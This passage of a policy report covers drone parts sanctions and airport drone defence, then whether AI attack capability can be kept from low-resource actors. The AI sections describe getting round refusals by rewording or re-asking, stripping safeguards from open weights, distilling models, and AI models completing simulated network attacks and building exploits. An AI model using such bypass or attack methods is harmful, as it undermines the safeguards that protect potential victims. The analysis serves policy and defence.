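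The measure will work as industrial policy only if American factories fill the gap. The FCC said the measure would strengthen domestic industry, but *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found it unclear how that would happen in the near future. Tollast put the combined output of three leading American makers of small multirotor drones at about 48,000 a year in mid-2025, about as many FPVs as Ukraine was using in a week. Parts made outside China can cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones.

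### Western electronics in Shahed drones

Sanctions on Russia are the broadest test of parts controls, because 39 countries coordinate them against a single state. The best-known figure on their failure comes from CSIS, which cites a study linking over 80 per cent of the Shahed's critical circuit boards and guidance systems to Western suppliers, often through third-party firms. CSIS does not name the study, so the figure is hard to check.

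*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) provides firmer evidence. It draws on work by Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines wreckage. Its investigators recorded nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones that they documented between 2022 and 2024. They could identify the brand of just over 1,400, and all but 15 of these, or about 99 per cent, were neither Russian nor Iranian. This figure is not directly comparable with the 80 per cent because it includes Chinese brands and minor parts.

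Some of the parts found in Russian drones are too new to have come from old stock. One Shahed that came down in April 2023 contained a Chinese component made that January. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* traced newer parts in drones from 2025. An Austrian company had delivered a motion sensor in July 2024 to a Hong Kong firm, and it then went to a Chinese company that the maker regarded as the end user. The sensor probably reached Russia inside a Chinese-made servo drive, a motor unit that moves the drone's control surfaces. A German company's spark plug, made and sold in China, arrived as part of a Chinese engine. In both cases, Russia could import the Western part without listing it on a customs form.

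Investigators found no evidence that manufacturers had been selling parts for these weapons directly to Russia since the invasion. Diversion usually happened further down the chain, among distributors. After hundreds of traces, they found that many supply chains ran through a handful of large distributors, which are the most promising place to intervene. Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that the FBI had closed down quite a number of supplies with help from Ukraine's security service.

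### Why export limits leak

In *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) found that dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are hard to restrict, and that roundabout routes make them hard to track. A government cannot ban a part used in washing machines and farm equipment without hurting the companies that make those products. If it bans sales only to certain buyers, a trader in a country without the ban can buy the part legally and resell it to them.

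DIIS adds that software is harder to restrict than hardware, and that sanctions and travel bans work better against states than against armed groups, which have less to lose. People can buy civilian drones on platforms such as Amazon. DIIS also mentions regulating drones by what they can do instead of whether they are "military", and controlling the few parts that turn a drone into a weapon, though it warns that groups would improvise around parts controls.

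AI processors have followed the same routes. Developers and students buy Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer module for robots and cameras, for ordinary projects. Ukrainians have found it in a Russian variant of the Shahed and in a newer attack drone, the V2U, according to TechSpot. In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, and judged that Russia still could not fully replace foreign high-tech components (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026)). OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that Nvidia released that module a year after closing its Russian offices, so Russia must have obtained it through others.

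Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that broke American export controls, but it has also said that used modules are available through many resellers it does not supply. TechSpot reports an estimate by American investigators that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia through grey-market routes in 2023. Although that is a tiny sum in the chip trade, if spent entirely on modules at an illustrative price of $500 each, it would have bought 34,000, more than twelve for every drone that Alabuga made that year. Drone makers need so few chips that customs officers would have to stop nearly all of them to limit production.

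### What the controls did change

Some researchers argue that the sanctions have worked better than the parts found in wreckage suggest. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics, followed 50 types of goods that Western governments consider most important for Russia's arms industry. Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period, although its factories needed more of them. Direct sales from the countries imposing sanctions almost disappeared, and China came to supply about three-quarters of the total.

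Russia also pays more than other buyers. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated that its premium on Chinese goods reached about 300 per cent in 2025, meaning that Russia paid four times as much as China's other customers. Across all suppliers, however, the premium was below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, so sanctions cannot explain all of it. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about cause and warn that the results depend heavily on method.

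Other studies also found that prices rose, but by different amounts. The Bank of Finland compared the value and quantity of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia (Fortune (2025)). CEPII (2025), a French research centre, studied Russian imports in general and attributed most of the rise to higher profits for suppliers outside the sanctions.

| Buyer and goods | What happened to the price |
|---|---|
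| Russia, war-critical goods from China | about four times what other customers paid, 2025 |
| Russia, war-critical goods from all suppliers | less than 50% above the world price for most of the war |
| Russia, Chinese ball bearings | doubled between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell by 13% |
| Russia, imports in general | up 12% after the invasion |
| Ukraine, some Chinese drone parts | tripled by early 2024 |

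The quality of parts suffered too. Euromaidan Press' *Sanctions hit harder than bombs* describes a Russian lawsuit in which a company's experts found scratches suggesting that the microchips it had received were second-hand. The court agreed and dismissed the supplier's claim. Russia has also had to make more parts itself. In a Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024, Russian parts made up 29 per cent of the components manufactured in 2021 but 94 per cent of those manufactured in 2024. Russia has not made the same shift in the Shahed, which it builds in far larger numbers. Chinese parts have replaced some of the cheaper Western ones in Shaheds, but a drone from 2026 still contained Western electronics made in 2025, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

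Higher prices for parts have a limited effect on the cost of attacking with cheap drones. Suppose that electronics account for $5,000 of a $35,000 Shahed, an invented share, and that Russia has to pay four times as much for them. The drone then costs $50,000, and if 90 per cent fail, the cost per target struck rises from $350,000 to $500,000. Raising the failure rate to 95 per cent, with the drone still at $35,000, would increase the cost per target more, to $700,000. By Ukrainian intelligence's estimates, a Shahed became cheaper between 2022 and 2025, and monthly production rose from about 640 in 2024 to 3,000 by the end of 2025.

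Sanctions may still have delayed that growth. The Moscow Times (2025) quoted a source close to the Russian government as saying that without Chinese technology Russia could not have made "a single missile, let alone a drone". If so, sanctions have raised the cost of Russian production without stopping it, and could have done far more damage if they had included China.

### Drones over Poland and European airports

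Even perfect parts controls would leave millions of drones already in use, so governments also have to protect places where drones could do harm. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during a raid on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter pilots shot down a few, and Poland closed several airports for hours, including the main one in Warsaw. Much of the wreckage came from decoys. A Polish minister later said that a missile fired by one of the defending fighters had probably damaged a house in the village of Wyryki.

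A $1 million AIM-9X that destroys a $3,500 decoy costs about 286 times as much as its target. But Poland fired only a few missiles that night, so closed airports, scrambled aircraft and a damaged house made up more of the total cost than this ratio suggests.

Two weeks later Copenhagen airport closed for nearly four hours after reports of large drones nearby, and Oslo also stopped flights. On 2 October sightings in Munich stopped 17 departures and stranded almost 3,000 passengers. In such cases it is often unclear who was flying the drone, or whether there was one at all. In December 2018 reported sightings disrupted about 1,000 flights at London's Gatwick airport, and police closed the case without identifying a pilot.

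### Why false alarms cost so much

Outside a war, drones are rare near any one site, while birds, aircraft and distant lights are common. If a hypothetical airport detector tracks 1,000 objects a day and mistakes one in 100 for a drone, it raises ten false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If a real drone appears once a month, only about one alarm in 300 is genuine.

The earlier test for firing an interceptor can be adapted. Let *K* be the cost of closing the airport, *s* the chance that an alarm is genuine, and *V* the damage that a real drone would be expected to do if flights continued. Closing pays when

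*s* × *V* > *K*

If a closure costs $1 million, *V* has to exceed $300 million to justify closing at every alarm. A detector that made one mistake in 1,000 would lower the threshold to about $30 million. The average drone near an airport would do less damage than that, because most would miss every aircraft. But the worst outcome is a crash that kills hundreds of people, and an airport manager who ignored a genuine warning would be held responsible. Staff therefore check alarms by eye or with a second sensor, and close the runway when they cannot rule a drone out.

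An intruder can close an airport for almost nothing. If a $500 drone causes a $1 million closure, the airport loses 2,000 times what the drone cost. A false report by telephone can also close an airport, at no cost to the caller. Shooting the drone down would not recover the money, because the flights would already have stopped.

### Shooting, jamming and who may do it

Shooting at a drone endangers people below, because the drone and any bullets or missiles that miss it fall to the ground. Jamming can disrupt an airport's radio and satellite navigation, and it has no effect on drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable or flying autonomously. Ukraine accepts these risks because the alternative is an explosion, but over a European city in peacetime, shooting at or jamming a drone can be more dangerous than the drone.

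Laws written for crewed aircraft limit who may act against a drone. In the United States a drone counts as an aircraft, so shooting at one can be a federal crime. Private companies may not use jammers either. When DJI removed its blocks, Hunterbrook warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to install counter-drone equipment, but most of their owners could legally do little more than detect a drone and call the police. In Germany the police are responsible for such threats in peacetime, and the constitution restricts what the army may do at home. A drone can leave before the airport, the police and the air force agree who should act.

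Governments began widening powers to stop drones in late 2025. In October, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down. The American defence act passed in December reportedly allowed trained state and local police to stop dangerous drones, a power previously limited to a few federal departments. As more people gain these powers, more people can make mistakes, such as firing at a news crew's drone or an aircraft's lights.

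In some countries, equipment has arrived more slowly than legal powers, and Colombia's national shield never reached a contract. Poland moved faster. Steckler's paper records that the Merops interceptor drone took part in a NATO live-fire demonstration at Nowa Dęba in November 2025. If one $15,000 Merops destroyed one decoy, the ratio of interceptor cost to decoy cost would be about 4 to 1 instead of 286 to 1. A raid like September's would then be much cheaper to stop, but someone would still have to decide whether to close the airports.

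## Attempts to keep AI attack capability from low-resource actors

Sanctions have made some drone parts several times more expensive for Russia, while the price of using AI has fallen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls 13-fold a year. Companies and governments have tried several ways of keeping dangerous AI from hackers and terrorists, and falling prices make all of them harder.

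### The price of a given ability

Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

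If a capability costs *A* today and its price falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *T* years it costs

*A* / *r*^(*T*)

If prices fall 13-fold a year, a capability that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. But 13-fold is an average, and prices fall fastest at the start. The price of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye think companies may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up.

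*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of ability fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, and that the cost of running the benchmarks had stayed flat or risen. An attacker who can make do with last year's ability therefore pays much less each year, while one who needs the best model may pay as much as before. The table applies the different estimates to a capability that costs $1 million today.

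| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 75-fold at first, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold | $27,000 | $2,800 |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 5-fold | $200,000 | $40,000 |

### From a test score to an attack

Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. An attack is a long chain of steps, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

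NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished this attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models, whose parameters are private, finished it in six and seven. AISI put the cost of one attempt at about $85 for two Claude models. At that price, a success would cost an average of $850 for a model that succeeds once in ten attempts and about $120 for one that succeeds seven times. A real network would cost more to break into, because the simulated one has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in.

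Some attacks are already cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

Even then, AI is only part of the cost of an attack. Suppose a criminal campaign costs $100,000, with $60,000 spent on AI and $40,000 on people, servers and moving the money. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would cut the total to about $44,600, and any further fall could save at most another $4,600. The saving is smaller still for small drones. A $70 guidance module added to a $500 drone makes up 12 per cent of the total, so free software would hardly change the price of an attack.

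### Who gets a new capability first

Cheaper AI also changes who can build a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the money that a developer spends on computing to train a model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and the training algorithm turns those operations into a model with performance

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

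Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Both make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount as before also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore move on to a higher level of performance and are usually the first to encounter any new danger.

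The computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years as chips improved, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. By a rough estimate, these gains together cut the cost of training about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, if a capability cost $100 million to train, a company with $1 million could match it after about three and a half years, and an individual with $10,000 after just over seven.

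Everyone else catches up with the leaders on tasks where extra performance stops being useful, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits. But leaders have also widened the gap by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

### Open-weight models and distillation

Companies release open-weight models that cost millions to train, so attackers do not have to wait seven years. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months.

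Epoch AI found that open models have lagged the best models in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* measured four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. Epoch AI also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best ones within a year.

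Distillation can shorten the lag. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the stronger model's ability without the cost of the original research. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, may be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which makes GLM, did not respond to Axios.

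Distillation may have limits as a way to copy attack capability. Kimi K3 is far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder, an AI news site, suggested distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if American providers refuse most requests for attack code, since a copy can learn from the original only through the answers it gives.

### Refusals, filters and account bans

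Whether a restriction on AI still works as prices fall depends on what it is meant to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. The frontier stays expensive, but a fixed capability, which is what a terrorist needs, gets cheaper every month.

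Safeguards on closed models are the most common restriction. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, filter questions and answers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Anthropic caught the extortionist with 17 victims and the Chinese state-backed group by watching accounts, but only after the attacks had begun. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that users find wordings that get round the refusals, thieves may steal a model, and some developers release models with no safeguards. Anyone with a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

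The safeguards on open-weight models did little to hinder AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, sometimes refused a hacking task, so the testers asked again. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, GLM-5.2 will help develop attacks on software, although it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

A tenfold fall in price makes open-weight models more attractive to criminals, while the safeguards on closed models stay the same. AISI's tests already show a larger price difference. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. Safeguards on a closed model therefore deny a determined attacker only the few months of progress by which open-weight models trail. They do more against people who don't know how to set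 up their own model.

### Holding a model back

A company can also keep a dangerous model to itself, or release it in stages, first to testers and trusted customers and later to everyone. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies through Project Glasswing. Pilz and colleagues recommend letting vetted researchers study a model's parameters without publishing them, because nobody can take back a published model.

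Withholding a model delays access to its capabilities only until another developer publishes a similar one. Falling training costs increase the number of developers able to do so. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 29 organisations that had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. Suppose each developer able to build some dangerous model has a 90 per cent chance of withholding it. With three developers, the chance that all of them do so is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. With 29, it is 5 per cent. A tenfold fall in training costs could move the number of developers able to build such a model from three towards 29.

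Thieves and careless insiders also shorten the delay. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

Withholding capable models also deprives defenders of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an intrusion. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers move faster, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The pace of software repair in 2026 supports Papadatos's view, at least for organisations less expert than Hugging Face.

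### Government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Early access lets officials find out what a model can do and warn power grid and hospital operators. If they used the whole period, it would lengthen an open-weight lag of four to seven months by a seventh to a quarter.

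Under the framework, officials review the hacking risk of certain closed models, which providers can monitor and withdraw. The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far, although nobody can withdraw those once they are released. CAISI has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but only after they were publicly available.

A review of the few most advanced models still works when prices fall, because few companies can afford to build them. It cannot cover every model that reaches a given level of capability, since dozens of developers may get there within a few years, and many of them will be outside the United States. The strongest open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, so a longer delay would need China's agreement. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has published essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on whether the two countries could coordinate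 against the misuse of AI by non-state groups.

### Limits on chips and on copying

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, to improve its AI hardware substantially by 2030 but finds that the controls limit the company's most important ways of scaling up. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

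These limits affect companies that want to train leading models, but they hardly affect a criminal who wants to run one. Toner calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Customs officers already struggle to find the few processors that a drone maker needs, and they would have nothing to look for if those prices fell tenfold.

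Chip controls might still help indirectly by slowing the Chinese companies that release open-weight models. The evidence is mixed. The lag in hacking ability that AISI measured narrowed while the controls were in force. Epoch AI estimated the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Pilz and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and look for suspicious activity. These checks could expose someone training a large model on rented machines, but a hacker who rents one machine for an afternoon would be hard to distinguish from a student.

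Providers can limit distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, by banning accounts that send unusually many questions. Suppose a copy needs ten million answers at one cent each, or $100,000. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that is $100 per account, which is hard to tell from ordinary use. If the price falls to a tenth of a cent, the copy costs $10,000 and each account spends $10. Falling prices therefore weaken limits based on spending, but not limits based on what customers ask. A provider that refuses to write any attack code also keeps it out of the copies.

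### A head start for defenders

Companies give defenders early access to a strong model so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Unlike the other measures, this does not depend on keeping anything from attackers for long. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) described a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic announced Mythos, and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale.

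In the earlier hacking example, each victim cost the attacker $150 when 40 per cent of organisations had not repaired the flaw. If preparing the attack and trying it on each organisation both became ten times cheaper, each victim would cost $15. Defenders would then have to cut the unrepaired share to 4 per cent to bring the cost back to $150.

They can do that, and because repairs last, the gain remains when the price of AI falls again. But they have little time. After Glasswing had run for almost seven months, the upper end of AISI's estimate of the lag, maintainers had released repairs for 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that software makers would also gain from delivering repairs to users sooner after publishing them, even if they find no more flaws.

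In April 2026, Mythos and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. If the lag AISI estimated held, open-weight models would match them between August and November, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether they will.

### Building defences during the adaptation time

Toner argues against indefinite restriction on the grounds that any given AI capability gets cheaper over time. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch large stocks at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that real nuclear controls have needed decades of diplomacy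 and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner proposes making the most of the time defenders have to adapt, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying wide release for a limited time, which she supports, or by learning of a dangerous capability earlier, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people with no training. If open-weight models trail the leading models by six months and evaluators can see a capability coming six months before it first appears, defenders have a year to prepare.

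To deal with hacking, she suggests training the operators of power, water and other essential services, building the newest AI models into widely used security software, and planning for recovery after a large attack. She presents these as a sketch because she is not a security specialist.

Bernardi and colleagues give a fuller account of possible defences. They follow a harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards and release decisions act on the first two stages. The other three are the target of what they call societal adaptation, which takes the spread of the capability as given. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

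Police cooperation across borders makes a ransomware attack on a hospital less likely, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Installing software fixes and limiting who can reach patient records are defences, because they make an attack less likely to succeed. Backup power and practice at restoring systems are remedies, because they reduce the harm a successful attack does to patients.

Defenders can lower the success rate of attacks and limit the damage from each success, and the effects of the two multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, 10 per cent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. If cheaper AI raises the number of attacks to 10,000, defenders can hold the damage at about $100 million by cutting both the success rate and the damage per success to roughly a third. Both reductions are within reach for a well-run hospital, but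 cutting only one of them to a tenth might not be.

Adaptation can be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood, and that new AI risks may emerge faster than institutions can respond. Ukraine was not ready for Russia's jet-powered drones despite more than a year's warning. Toner concedes that her approach might fail if several threats arrived within a few years, or if somebody found a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still thinks using the time well is a better bet than trying to stop the spread.

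### Biological weapons and the case for waiting longer

People adapt to hacking partly by learning from attacks. After one company is hacked, others install the fix, and most of society carries on. But a contagious pathogen might kill a great many people before anyone could learn from it.

If *n* groups try such an attack in a year and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success is

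1 − (1 − *s*)^(*n*)

If ten groups each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per year (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1 per cent a year. If cheaper AI let 100 groups try, it would rise to 9.5 per cent. Defences that halved each group's chance would still leave the total at almost 5 per cent. Delaying the spread of the capability by a year would avoid most of that year's higher risk, which could justify restrictions that would be excessive against ransomware.

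Better models may not help the defence enough. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They argue that governments should watch for capabilities like this and prepare ways to restrict them before they spread, possibly including a halt to particular lines of research.

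AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. This is limited evidence about weapons, which also require materials and practical laboratory skill. Toner cites a statement by OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and concludes that the adaptation time for that capability had already begun. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. Open-weight models may not trail by the same four to seven months in biology as in hacking, since AISI says that its hacking results cannot be carried over to other fields.

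Restrictions have drawbacks here too. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of virology would be less useful to terrorists, but also to students and to scientists fighting disease. Toner's objection also applies more strongly the longer a restriction has to last, because more and more people will be able to train a model with the forbidden knowledge.

Toner agrees with Pilz and colleagues more than their different emphases suggest. Both accept that there is a delay and want governments to use it. They differ mainly over what to do if defences are still inadequate when the delay ends. Pilz and colleagues would then consider restricting the technology itself, although they doubt that anyone could fully control its spread.

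Both also favour controls on what an attacker needs besides the model. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and governments can control some laboratory equipment. Toner would add stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring of outbreaks, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens at once. These measures should hold up better than limits on models, because a tenfold fall in the price of AI does not make a laboratory cheaper. But a buyer turned away by one DNA supplier can go to another that does not screen.
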